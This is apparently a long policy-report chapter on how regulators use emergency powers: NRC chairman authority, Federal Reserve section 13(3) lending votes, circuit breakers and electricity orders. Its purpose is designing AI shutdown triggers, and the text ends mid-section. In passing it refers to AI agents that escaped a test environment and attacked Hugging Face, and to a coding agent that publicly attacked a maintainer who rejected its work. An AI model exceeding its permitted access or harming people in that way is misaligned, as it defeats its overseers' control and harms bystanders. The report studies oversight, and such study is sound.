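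The members expected the original plan to cause friction and distrust. The chairman would appoint all but two of the key staff, supervise nearly everyone, and largely control what information the other members received. A chairman in the minority could use these powers to frustrate the majority. The members also pointed out that the president appoints the chairman and can remove him from that post, so a strong chairman would give the White House more influence over nuclear safety, which it would exercise in private and without accountability. They concluded that the plan combined the worst features of a board and a single administrator.

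But they did not oppose the emergency power. They asked for the right to take up any matter by majority vote, so that the chairman could act unless a majority stopped him, and said he could still deal with emergencies as necessary. So by 1980 even the board's strongest defenders accepted that its five members should not run an accident response by committee. Their proposed override was a good idea because the chairman would not have had to wait for a vote, and the board could have stopped him if he went too far.

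The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, took a middle position. It had found the NRC complacent and badly led in its first five years. GAO's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* (1980) supported a stronger chairman for daily operations but favored a board for deciding policy. It suggested changing the plan to address the commissioners' concerns about appointing senior staff.

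A week later, the president partly did so. The amendments in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Message to the Congress Transmitting Amendments to Reorganization Plan* (Carter, 1980) gave the board a say in four more appointments, including the executive director and the head of inspections, and required the chairman to keep the other members "fully and currently informed". They did not include the majority override. On May 30, the House rejected a resolution to block the plan.

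The duty to inform in section 3 is weaker than the general duty because it applies only as far as the emergency permits. A chairman who says he is acting in an emergency can therefore argue that he owes his colleagues less information, and without that information they may have trouble proving him wrong.

### Fukushima

This problem arose in 2011, when Gregory Jaczko was chairman. On March 11 an earthquake and tsunami crippled the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Jaczko used the chairman's emergency authority to lead the NRC's response, but he did not formally declare an emergency. The other commissioners complained that he had not clearly told them he was using these powers and had left them out of important decisions.

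He may not have been entitled to use them. Section 3 covers emergencies at a particular facility, or involving particular materials, that the NRC licenses or regulates, and the NRC regulates no reactors in Japan. The version of its regulations on FindLaw, current to January 2025, similarly describes the power as covering an emergency involving an NRC licensee. American plants were thousands of miles away and in no immediate danger, though one could argue that fallout might have reached them.

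Jaczko had a better argument about the missing declaration, because the plan lists declaring an emergency among the things the chairman may do and does not say that he must do it first. He also may not have needed emergency powers for much of his work. The plan already makes the chairman the NRC's principal executive and official spokesman, which largely justifies sending experts to Tokyo and briefing the White House. That makes his use of section 3 stranger, since its main additional effect was to weaken his colleagues' claims to be consulted.

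Jaczko's most important decision came on March 16, when the NRC recommended that Americans within 50 miles of the plant leave. Japan had evacuated people to about 12 miles and told those out to about 19 miles to stay indoors. For accidents in the United States, the NRC's plans provide for evacuation within about ten miles. The advice rested partly on the mistaken belief that a pool of used fuel at one of the reactors had lost its water, which Jaczko also told Congress that day.

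A single decision-maker with emergency authority had made the same kind of mistake as the staff in Bethesda 32 years earlier, relying on bad information from a damaged plant. The mistake was defensible, since nobody could get close enough to look into the pool, and dangerous contamination did turn up well beyond Japan's original zone. But it is further evidence that putting one person in charge doesn't correct bad information.

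The quarrel was about much more than Fukushima. In June 2011 the NRC's inspector general found that Jaczko had acted within his authority when he halted the agency's review of a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, but had not been forthcoming with some of the other commissioners about his intentions. The commissioners of 1980 had predicted something very close to this. In October all four of his colleagues, two Democrats and two Republicans, wrote to the White House that his conduct was seriously damaging the agency. They accused him of bullying staff and withholding information from the board. Jaczko denied the accusations. He and his colleagues did disagree about the safety reforms he wanted after Fukushima, and his defenders thought the other commissioners were resisting those reforms. He announced his resignation in May 2012.

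Congress later improved the emergency power. A January 2014 spending law requires a chairman who starts using section 3 to notify the other members and four congressional committees within one day, and to explain why the circumstances justify it. He must then report to the committees every week until he gives up the power, and notify them within a day of giving it up. These requirements would have settled the argument of March 2011 almost immediately, though the law still sets no expiry and requires no vote.

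The history gives some support for placing emergency power inside a board. The chairman can act as quickly as a department head, and the board's specialists know the facts better than most departments would. No accident as serious as Three Mile Island has happened at an American reactor since 1980, so section 3 is untested in the kind of emergency it was written for. The one big dispute about section 3 arose because neither the trigger nor the start of the emergency was clear.

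However, a tighter trigger would exclude some emergencies. If an AI statute copied section 3 and covered only the models a board had licensed, the chair would be powerless when a foreign company's model attacked American hospitals. A trigger based on harm in the United States would cover that case, but the chair would also need some power over American networks or data centers, since the developer might ignore an order.

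### Firing a commissioner

By law, the president may remove an NRC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. On June 13, 2025, Trump fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving any of these reasons. Hanson, a Democrat, had been chairman under President Biden, and his term ran until 2029. He said the dismissal was contrary to existing law. A White House spokeswoman defended it, saying organizations are more effective when their leaders work toward the same goals.

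Trump had also reduced the NRC's independence in other ways. In February 2025 he ordered independent agencies to send their significant regulations to the White House for review. In May he ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules and generally to decide on new reactor applications within 18 months. There is a reasonable case for faster licensing, and these orders do not change section 3. But a commissioner who thought a chairman was mishandling an emergency would now have seen what can happen to members the president considers out of step.

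After *Slaughter*, the legal protection that Hanson relied on is probably gone, since the NRC can order private companies to shut down their reactors.

The president has always been able to transfer the emergency power by choosing a different commissioner as chairman. Now the president could also dismiss the other four commissioners, who write the chairman's guidelines and receive his report. Removing them would not end an emergency or stop the chairman from issuing orders, because section 3 does not require their approval. It would leave him answering to fewer people, and the president could dismiss those who remained.

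The commissioners warned in 1980 that a strong chairman would mean more White House control, which now looks like their best objection. If Congress wanted an AI board to be more independent of the president than a department is, it could rotate emergency duty among the board's members, so that the president would not know in advance who would decide. The president could still fire the member on duty, but would have to do it publicly, during the crisis.

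## The Federal Reserve's emergency lending votes

In a nuclear emergency, the commission's chairman takes over the powers of the whole board. The Federal Reserve's board still has to vote in an emergency, but two members can be enough. The Fed has used its emergency powers far more often than the nuclear commission has, and its record is the best evidence that a board can keep up with a fast crisis. It lent $12.9 billion overnight in March 2008, and in 2023 it helped to guarantee every deposit at a failed bank within a weekend. But the board also stretched its legal authority, and no court ruled on the most disputed case for almost seven years.

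### Five votes, or as few as two

The Fed's Board of Governors has seven seats. Twelve regional reserve banks do the lending, and the one in New York handles most dealings with Wall Street. The reserve banks normally lend only to banks that take deposits. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which Congress added in 1932, allows the governors to authorize loans to other borrowers in "unusual and exigent circumstances". The Act does not define this phrase, so the governors themselves decide whether circumstances qualify.

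Before 2010, the borrower could be any individual, partnership or corporation that could not get adequate credit from a bank. The loan had to be "secured to the satisfaction" of the reserve bank. According to *United States*, the Yale New Bagehot Project's case study of the Bear Stearns loan, Fed lawyers took this to mean that the Fed had to be reasonably confident of getting all its money back.

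At least five governors must normally vote for such a loan. U.S. Code's *Enumerated powers*, the text of 12 U.S.C. § 248, contains two exceptions in paragraph (r). If fewer than five governors are in office, all of them must agree. If enough are in office but some are out of reach, the others can go ahead, provided that:

- at least two governors are available, all of those available take part, and they are unanimous
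- they find that the circumstances are unusual and exigent, that the borrower cannot get enough credit elsewhere, and that the loan is necessary to prevent or reduce serious harm to the economy or the financial system
- they have tried every means of contacting their colleagues, and cannot wait until they reach them
- the Board can demand repayment at any time.

They must write these findings down and, as soon as practicable, send the record to the absent governors and the chairs of two congressional committees.

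Congress wrote this fallback in November 2002. Before then, lawyers at the New York Fed thought it might be physically impossible to gather five governors in a crisis, so their "Doomsday Book", a binder on the bank's emergency powers, described how to lend to a company through an ordinary bank without using section 13(3). They later noted in the book that the relaxed voting requirement had made this workaround less necessary. Officials who expect a legal procedure to fail in a crisis will look for a way around it, so a workable fallback can keep them within the law.

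### Bear Stearns, March 13–17, 2008

Bear Stearns, an investment bank with about $399 billion in assets, funded much of its business with short-term loans that lenders could refuse to renew. On the evening of Thursday, March 13, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) told Fed and Treasury officials on a conference call that the firm lacked the funding to meet its obligations, as Geithner, then president of the New York Fed, later testified. Bear expected to file for bankruptcy the next morning.

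Geithner told his lawyers to find a way to lend within a few hours. They took the idea from the Doomsday Book. The New York Fed would lend to JPMorgan Chase, which would pass the money on to Bear. JPMorgan told Bear about the loan at about 6:45 on Friday morning, the transaction went through at about 7:30, and the two companies announced it just before 9:00, half an hour before the stock market opened.

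The loan also needed the governors' approval, because the collateral belonged to Bear and JPMorgan was not liable if Bear failed to repay. Two of the seven seats were vacant, according to LawFuel, and a third governor was returning from Helsinki. The remaining four used the fallback and voted unanimously, as the Federal Reserve Board's *Report Pursuant to Section 129 of the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act* confirms.

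The time of the vote is less certain. WSWS's *Fed minutes show extent of Bear Stearns crisis* (2008), a socialist news site's account that quotes the minutes, says the governors met at 9:15. If so, they voted about 15 minutes after the companies announced the loan. The Fed's press release, issued after 10:15, said the governors had voted to approve the arrangement "announced by JPMorgan Chase and Bear Stearns this morning".

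The episode is good evidence that a vote need not delay emergency action, but weaker evidence that the vote served as a check on the decision. At 9:15, a governor with doubts would have had to cancel a rescue the markets had already heard about. Two of Geithner's senior colleagues in New York had opposed the loan, so the officials who arranged it did hear objections.

The loan was made quickly but did not restore confidence in Bear. Its shares rose about 10 percent at the market open, then fell almost 40 percent within half an hour. Lenders still refused to deal with the firm, and all three major rating agencies downgraded it that afternoon. At 6:30 that evening, Geithner and Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson told Bear's chief executive to find a buyer by the end of the weekend. Nobody had announced the loan's size, and people disagreed about its length. The governors had authorized up to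 28 days, and the companies announced "an initial period of up to 28 days", but the New York Fed's lawyers had written an overnight loan that ran until Monday. An emergency AI order written overnight could easily contain the same kind of mistake about when it expires.

The governors met again on Sunday at 3:45 p.m. All five took part, two by telephone, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Minutes of the Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2008). The Federal Reserve Board (2008) dated its notice of this closed meeting the same day, which shows that a board's notice requirement need not take long. The governors approved a new program of overnight loans to securities dealers and a loan of up to $30 billion against Bear's riskier assets so that JPMorgan would buy the firm.

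Since the law required five votes and only five governors were in office, each of them had a veto that Sunday, but none used it. On Monday Bear repaid Friday's loan plus nearly $4 million in interest. The Fed published the minutes of both meetings 15 weeks later, on June 27.

### AIG, September 16, 2008

American International Group (AIG), a huge insurer, had guaranteed mortgage-related securities and had to hand over more cash as their value fell. It warned the New York Fed about its cash shortage on Friday, September 12. Officials spent the next four days hoping that private lenders would step in. The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt early on Monday, and by Tuesday it was clear that nobody would lend AIG enough.

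That day, the governors authorized a loan of up to $85 billion, which the Federal Reserve Board (2008) announced at 9:00 p.m. They had found that a disorderly failure of AIG could add to the already serious fragility of financial markets. In exchange for the loan, the government would get 79.9 percent of the company, as ThinkAdvisor's *USA To Acquire AIG (With Updates)* (2008) reported the next morning. AIG's directors had a few hours to accept or face bankruptcy.

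A department could hardly have moved faster, since the search for an alternative took up most of the four days. But the vote did not moderate the terms. Boards can apparently take advantage of a company's desperation as readily as cabinet secretaries can. The governors obtained something that section 13(3) does not mention, much as Commerce obtained Anthropic's promises about future models while Fable 5 was offline.

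By November 2008, the $85 billion loan to AIG already needed revising. Officials cut the credit line to $60 billion and eased the terms, according to the Financial Stability Oversight Board's *FINSOB Minutes November 9 2008* (2008). AIG repaid the loan in January 2011.

### The complaint that the Fed stretched its power

Paul Volcker, a former Fed chairman, said in April 2008 that the Bear Stearns rescue had taken the Fed to "the very edge of its lawful and implied powers". Section 13(3) allows the Fed to lend, but Bear's riskiest assets needed a buyer, so the New York Fed set up a company, Maiden Lane LLC, and lent it $28.8 billion. Maiden Lane bought the assets with this loan and $1.2 billion from JPMorgan. Legally the Fed had made a loan, but it took most of the risk that an owner would.

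Rescues also encourage firms to take more risks because they expect another rescue. Economists call this moral hazard. Regulators usually limit it by supervising the firms they protect, but the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Turmoil* points out that the Fed did not regulate Bear Stearns or AIG.

Other critics objected to secrecy and conflicts of interest. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, sat on the New York Fed's board while his bank benefited from the Fed's loans. Senator Bernie Sanders called it unacceptable "for so few people to wield so much unchecked power", in remarks quoted in POGO's *GAO Raises Serious Concerns about Conflicts of Interest and Inadequate Transparency*.

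Starr International, a large AIG shareholder run by the insurer's former chief executive, Maurice Greenberg, sued the government over the terms of the rescue in 2011, seeking tens of billions of dollars. In June 2015, a judge of the Court of Federal Claims held that the Fed had no authority to demand ownership of the company in return for a loan. He awarded no damages, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and left the shareholders with nothing. In 2017 an appeals court threw out the finding of illegality because the claim belonged to AIG, whose directors had decided not to sue. The court did not decide whether the Fed had been allowed to take the stake. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2018.

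Nearly ten years after the loan, the courts had not settled whether its main condition was legal. The first ruling took almost seven years, so a court cannot replace a quick review by somebody else. The award of zero damages would also worry an AI developer. Bear and AIG needed the Fed's money to survive, whereas a healthy company that lost its main product to a mistaken order would have losses a court could measure.

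The emergency also lasted a long time. The Fed had not made a section 13(3) loan since the Great Depression, but its governors invoked the power four times in March 2008 alone, according to a 2011 GAO audit. When they created the lending program for securities dealers, they discussed whether it should initially last six months. According to Board minutes, they expanded it later that year on the grounds that the unusual and exigent circumstances had continued since March. The program closed on February 1, 2010, after more than 22 months.

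This partly fits Justice Jackson's fear that emergency powers create emergencies. But the financial system really was in danger for much of that time. The governors then closed nearly all of the programs, including five on that same day in February, although no court or legislature forced them to.

### The limits of 2010, and the test of 2020

Congress tightened section 13(3) in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, its main response to the financial crisis. The Fed can no longer use the section to rescue a single company. The new conditions are:

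- The loans must be part of a program with broad-based eligibility. A Fed rule of 2015 interprets this as at least five eligible borrowers.
- The borrowers must not be insolvent.
- The treasury secretary must approve the program in advance.
- The Fed must report to Congress within seven days and then every 30 days.
- The Fed must publish the borrowers' names and the size of their loans one year after it ends the program.

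The Federal Reserve's *Emergency Credit* explains that the five-vote rule and the two-member fallback still apply. Dodd-Frank also lets the GAO audit future emergency programs, although POGO's *Three Takeaway Lessons from GAO Audit of Federal Reserve* notes that the public cannot see an audit until a year after the program closes.

In March 2020, the pandemic tested whether these conditions would slow the Fed down. The Fed revived three programs from 2008 in two days, and Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin approved each one before the Fed announced it. The table compares how long the programs took to start.

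| Program | 2008: announced, then open | 2020: announced, then open |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to securities dealers | March 16, March 17 (1 day) | March 17, March 20 (3 days) |
| Support for money market funds | September 19, September 22 (3 days) | March 18, March 23 (5 days) |
| Purchases of companies' short-term debt | October 7, October 27 (20 days) | March 17, April 14 (28 days) |

All three took longer in 2020. But Treasury's approval came before the announcement, so it does not explain the extra days afterwards, which the Fed spent setting the programs up. The Fed also announced entirely new programs that spring, which took far longer to design than to vote for. The one for medium-sized businesses did not buy its first loans until July, nearly three months after the Fed had set out its terms.

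The table would leave out any time the Fed and Treasury spent negotiating before each announcement. Mnuchin also wanted these programs, and nobody needed to rescue one large firm, which Dodd-Frank would have barred the Fed from doing under section 13(3). So 2020 is good evidence that requiring a second signature adds little delay when the second official agrees, but it is weak evidence about what happens when he doesn't.

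In November 2020, Mnuchin refused to extend several of the programs beyond December 31. The Fed said publicly that it would have preferred to keep all of them, but it let them expire. Here an executive official ended a board's emergency measures, whereas advocates of board procedures usually expect the board to restrain the executive. If extending an AI shutdown also required both a board vote and a secretary's signature, either the board or the secretary could end the shutdown by refusing to extend it. The disadvantage is that an administration friendly to a developer could end a restriction that was still needed.

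### Silicon Valley Bank, March 10–12, 2023

Customers of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies, withdrew $42 billion on Thursday, March 9, 2023. They were trying to take out another $100 billion on Friday morning when California's regulator closed the bank and handed it to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The FDIC insures deposits up to $250,000, but most of the money at SVB was above that limit.

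When a bank fails, the FDIC must normally choose the method that costs its insurance fund least. This usually means that large depositors lose some of their money. The *systemic-risk exception* allows it to protect them if the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. Using the exception takes three steps:

1. Two thirds of the FDIC's board must recommend it in writing.
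2. Two thirds of the Fed's governors must do the same.
3. The treasury secretary must then make the determination, in consultation with the president.

The FDIC had five board members and the Fed six governors, so each needed four votes. Both voted unanimously on Sunday. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen consulted President Joe Biden and approved the exception for SVB and for Signature Bank in New York, which had failed that day. At 6:15 p.m., a little over two days after SVB closed, the agencies announced that all depositors would have access to their money on Monday morning. At the same time, the Fed announced a new program of loans to banks under section 13(3), which Yellen had approved, as Dodd-Frank requires.

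Two boards, a cabinet secretary and a president had therefore agreed in one weekend on an action that Congress had deliberately made difficult. It helped that everybody involved worked on banking in Washington and that the government had used the exception in 2008. Most importantly, the banks were closed for the weekend. Officials decided on both the Bear Stearns sale and the SVB guarantee on a Sunday, with Monday's opening as the deadline. AI agents do not stop for the weekend, and the attack on Hugging Face first did harm on a Saturday.

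The decision was also controversial because it protected wealthy companies that had ignored the insurance limit and charged other banks about $16 billion to cover the cost of both failures. Some of its defenders think it prevented runs on many other banks on Monday, which is plausible but impossible to prove. The statute does at least require the GAO to review every use of the exception and report to Congress.

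### Lending money and stopping a company

The number of voters seems to have added very little delay in any of these cases. An AI board could easily copy the Fed's telephone voting, its fallback for when members can't be reached, and its practice of sending written findings to Congress. It could also keep its own Doomsday Book, with draft orders and the names of the people at each developer and data center who can carry them out.

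The Fed's advantages in information are harder to copy. It has a large staff, continuous data from the banks it supervises and more than a century of experience. It had less information about Bear Stearns, though, because the SEC supervised that firm. The New York Fed's staff had to estimate overnight how badly Bear's failure would disrupt the payments system and whether its collateral was good enough. But Bear wanted help, so it told them about its problem, opened its books and signed the papers. A developer that might receive a shutdown order has reasons to report late and dispute the facts.

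An unnecessary loan and an unnecessary shutdown also harm different people. An unnecessary loan against good collateral is repaid with interest, so the Fed can act on weak evidence, even if the loan encourages some reckless borrowing later. When a board shuts down a harmless model, the developer and its customers lose business that they don't recover when the model comes back. An AI board should therefore usually check more carefully before a shutdown than the Fed needs to before a loan, and the extra checking takes time.

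The Fed's record of giving orders is much weaker. Its supervisors had overseen SVB for years, and when the bank failed it had 31 unresolved warnings about its safety and soundness, about three times as many as similar banks had. According to the Fed's own review in April 2023, staff spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement with SVB, which failed before they delivered it. The review attributed this partly to a culture in which supervisors kept gathering evidence and seeking consensus before they acted. Telling a reluctant company to change what it is doing resembles an AI shutdown much more than lending does, and the Fed was slow to do it even with all its data and staff.

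Two of the Fed's legal rules would need changing for AI. One is Dodd-Frank's requirement that emergency lending programs have broad-based eligibility, which makes it hard for the Fed to favor one company, whereas a shutdown order will usually have to name one. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a trigger based on what a model can do or has done, that the board would have to apply to every developer.

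The two-member fallback is riskier still. An AI board's members would probably lack the Fed governors' job security, so a president could fire most of them, and under the rule for vacancies the few who remained could use the board's emergency powers if they all agreed. Read literally, that rule would let a single remaining member act alone. An AI statute could keep the fallback for when members are traveling but require a fixed minimum number of votes regardless of vacancies.

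## Stock market circuit breakers and stopping rules set in advance

The Fed's governors needed a night to approve the loan to Bear Stearns. On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in under half an hour, too fast for any president or board to respond. An exchange's computer paused futures trading for five seconds, which ended the worst of the fall in that market.

A *circuit breaker* is a rule that halts trading automatically when prices move by a set amount. People choose the trigger and the length of the halt beforehand, so nobody has to make those decisions during a crash.

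### The flash crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, shares were already down more than 4 percent amid worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate futures and securities, the company's program sold at a pace tied to recent trading volume and ignored the price. High-frequency traders passed the contracts rapidly back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

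The E-mini fell more than 5 percent in about four and a half minutes, starting at 2:41. By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of that morning's level. Duffy (2010), chairman of CME Group, which owns the exchange, told the Senate that the price had just dropped 12.75 points in roughly half a second.

At that moment CME's "stop logic" paused the E-mini. This software detects cascades of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. *The Flash Crash*, a paper in the Journal of Finance, explains that an auction then set a new starting price. The price rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes, according to CME Group.

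The regulators' slides (SEC, 2010) also date the rebound to the pause. Buyers had been disappearing for several minutes and came back within seconds, which suggests that the pause caused the rebound, though timing alone can't prove it.

The pause covered only CME's futures. Many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes because the firms that usually buy them had withdrawn. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent above or below those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share. The exchanges later canceled those trades. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00, so an official who learned of the crash at 2:45 and took up to an hour to decide could have acted after it was over.

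The pause also worked before anyone knew the cause. CME could pause the E-mini without identifying a culprit because all E-mini trading went through its computers. Regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation, and people have argued since about how much blame the mutual fund company deserves. AI agents have no common exchange, although each developer controls the servers that run its own hosted models. So nobody could stop the agents attacking Hugging Face at their source until somebody worked out whose they were.

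Markets also have the advantage that an exchange can cancel a bad trade. An AI trigger has to work earlier because some harms, such as an attacker learning a password, can't be undone.

### Who sets the thresholds

The stock exchanges already had a market-wide circuit breaker in 2010, but its lowest trigger was a 10 percent fall and the market fell about 9 percent. Five weeks later the SEC approved pauses for selected stocks, at first only those in the S&P 500, that moved 10 percent or more within five minutes, as WatersTechnology's *SEC Approves Circuit Breaker Revamp* reported. In 2012 it approved a replacement, which blocks trades outside a moving price band, and new market-wide thresholds:

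| Fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close | Before 3:25 p.m. | At or after 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13 percent | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20 percent | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

The exchanges write these rules, and the SEC, a commission with five seats, approves or rejects them after inviting public comment. In July 2021, the New York Stock Exchange applied to make the 2012 rules permanent. The SEC agreed more than eight months later, in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022), although nobody had commented. The SEC had objected that the exchange had not committed to taking part in system tests or to checking regularly whether the design still made sense. The final rules require both, plus a report within six months of any halt. The delay did no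 harm because the temporary rules stayed in force throughout.

Regulators and exchanges have had to correct the thresholds repeatedly. The first ones, from 1988, were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones index, then equal to 12 and 19 percent. By 1996 share prices had risen so much that the same falls were only 4.5 and 7 percent. The SEC approved higher point thresholds, but in October 1997 a fall of about 4.5 percent still halted the market. The exchanges then switched to percentages, but set them too high for the flash crash to trigger a halt. An AI trigger stated as a fixed number, such as a count of agents or a sum of money, could go out of date much faster.

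### March 2020

The 2012 thresholds were first used in the early weeks of the pandemic. The S&P 500 reached the 7 percent trigger on four days.

| Date | Halt began | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.2% | 12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The exchanges promptly stopped trading in more than 9,000 stocks and funds each time. Some trading continued in related markets, according to SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Proposed* (2021). Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades that came after the halts. CME's staff stopped its futures by hand after hearing the news on a conference call, which took about a minute, and some 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. The staff were slower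 than the software even though they were already on the call and had nothing left to decide.

It is much less clear whether the halts calmed anyone. The exchanges concluded that they did because prices swung less afterwards, but the SEC called this evidence inconclusive. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening bell, so there was almost no earlier trading to compare, and prices normally settle as the morning goes on. The SEC did find that the halts did not appear to have done any harm.

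A trigger could make a crash worse. Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before they are locked in, which pushes the price to the threshold. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 with thresholds of 5 and 7 percent. It closed the market early on two of its first four days, and regulators then suspended it. That year, an advisory subcommittee cited China's experience when it suggested raising the American threshold from 7 to 10 percent.

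The American exchanges answered that the index fell 6.07 percent on March 11, 2020, before turning back, and stopped short of 13 percent on March 16, but two near misses are weak evidence. Research on China's limits for individual stocks is also divided. *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020) reports a magnet effect, while *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports the opposite. *Critical Market Crashes* notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers and some of the largest losses around the 1987 crash, though countries with fragile markets may be more likely to adopt strict rules.

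Evasion is a more likely problem than panic for AI. If an attacker knows that a rule will stop his agents after 1,000 failed logins in an hour, he can tell them to make only 900.

### The SEC's emergency orders

Circuit breakers only cover crises that somebody foresaw. For other crises, section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act lets the SEC change trading rules at once, without the usual notice and comment. The SEC can do this only in an "emergency", which the statute defines mainly as sudden and excessive price swings, or a breakdown in settling trades, that threaten orderly markets. An order can last up to ten business days. If the emergency continues, the SEC can extend the order up to a total of 30 calendar days, and the president can end it sooner.

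On September 18, 2008, three days after Lehman Brothers failed, the SEC used this power to ban short selling in the shares of 799 financial companies. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Officials feared that short sellers would bring down more banks. The list soon grew to nearly 1,000 companies, including General Motors. The ban ended on October 8.

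Later studies of the bans were mostly unfavorable. *Shackling Short Sellers* (2013), by Ekkehart Boehmer, Charles Jones and Xiaoyan Zhang, compared banned stocks with similar ones that traders could still short. Trading in the banned stocks became more expensive and their prices more erratic, especially for large companies. The banned stocks rose at first, but the government was announcing its bank rescue at the same time, so the study could not separate the two effects. *Short-Selling Bans Around the World* (2013), by Alessandro Beber and Marco Pagano, examined 30 countries and found that bans made shares harder to trade and generally failed to support prices, with the United States a possible exception.

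That December, Christopher Cox, then the SEC's chairman, said the commission would not do it again, given what it had since learned. He also said that Treasury Secretary Paulson and the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, had pressed him to act immediately. A board can therefore make a hurried mistake too, particularly when the executive tells it there is no time to think.

But the mistake lasted less than three weeks, and by law could not have lasted much longer. Ackerman objects to fixed limits because a real emergency may outlast them. The SEC found a reasonable solution. It let the ban lapse but kept a different measure from the same period, a rule against failing to deliver shares after selling them. It reissued this as a temporary rule, took comments, and made it permanent in 2009. Commerce's order against Anthropic lasted "until further notice", so the department faced no such pressure to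 either drop the restriction or justify it.

### What could an AI trigger measure?

The S&P 500 is public, changes continuously while the market is open, and means the same thing to everyone. The signs of a loss of control over an AI are mostly in a company's private logs, and engineers can disagree about what they mean. On June 27, OpenAI's staff looked at a real warning about the agents that later attacked Hugging Face and let the test continue.

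In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote eight criteria, arranged as a flowchart, for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, and tested them on ten incidents. Some events lead straight to escalation, even if nobody has been harmed yet: a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of the developer's control. They took this from the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

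The flowchart escalated five incidents, issued a lesser alert for two and discarded three. It worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. It worked less well when the harm was gradual or facts were missing. One of the two alerts was for a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it, so there would have been no one to receive an automatic order.

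The exercise has clear limits. The researchers tested their own criteria, on paper, with only ten cases and a good deal of judgment, and an incident that deserves an international response does not necessarily call for a shutdown. Their explanation of the failures is more useful than the score. A trigger depends on agreed definitions, and both depend on somebody having the data. They found three gaps in the data:

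- A developer can see its model give dangerous help but usually can't see what the user does next. The people who see the damage can't see the conversation.
- A pattern spread across several developers is invisible to each of them. Sharing anonymized data could fix this.
- Some evidence never reaches any developer. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered a cluster of Russian influence operations that AI companies' logs would not have revealed, even if the companies had pooled them.

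Gomez and colleagues also criticize existing law for applying too late. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. A stock market circuit breaker halts trading when prices fall by a set amount, whether or not any investor has gone bankrupt.

Their proposal for gradual harms works much like a circuit breaker. Regulators would establish a normal rate for a given harm and act on an abnormal change in it, much as exchanges measure a fall in prices from the previous day's close. Exchanges already have that baseline, but nobody yet knows the normal rates of AI harms because few incidents are on record and private companies hold most of the usage data.

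### A temporary automatic hold

Some AI signals are nearly as clear as a price. If a developer tests agents that are supposed to have no internet access, network equipment can record even one successful connection to an outside address, and nobody has to interpret what the agents intended.

Suppose a statute makes such a connection a trigger. Software that the agents cannot reach automatically freezes the test for four hours, preserves the agents' memory and logs, and alerts the developer and a board member on duty. The board member can end the freeze early or extend it to three days. Any longer freeze requires a vote of the full board after the company has had a hearing.

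In July 2026 this hold would have begun more than three days before the agents first took data from Hugging Face. The engineers might still have persuaded the board member to restart the test, but the agents would have stayed frozen while they tried.

Choosing a trigger is harder for a model already in public use, because customers' agents connect to the internet all day. The trigger would have to be a less reliable sign, such as a sudden jump in attempted break-ins, and there would be more false alarms. These are tolerable if the holds are short. If wrongly switching off a model costs its customers $2 million an hour, as in the earlier illustration, a mistaken 15-minute hold costs $500,000. A hundred of them would cost as much as one mistaken order that lasted 25 hours. But even 15 minutes could be dangerous for a customer such as a hospital, so the hold should stop agents from starting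 new tasks before it cuts off the whole service.

The two cases also need different defaults when the hold expires. A frozen test can stay frozen until somebody approves a restart, because waiting does little harm. A public service should resume unless somebody with authority extends the hold, since otherwise a false alarm at night would cause a long shutdown if nobody answered the phone.

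## Electricity emergency orders since 2025 and the risk of a permanent emergency

An expiry date does little to limit an emergency order if the official who issued it can renew it alone. Since May 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, has issued seven orders in a row, each for about 90 days, to keep one coal plant in Michigan open. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that he had no authority to issue the first order, and two months later he issued the seventh.

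Congress transferred the power he used from a board to a department, so his orders are a good test of the fear that officials given emergency powers because they can act quickly will keep using them because it is convenient.

### What section 202(c) allows

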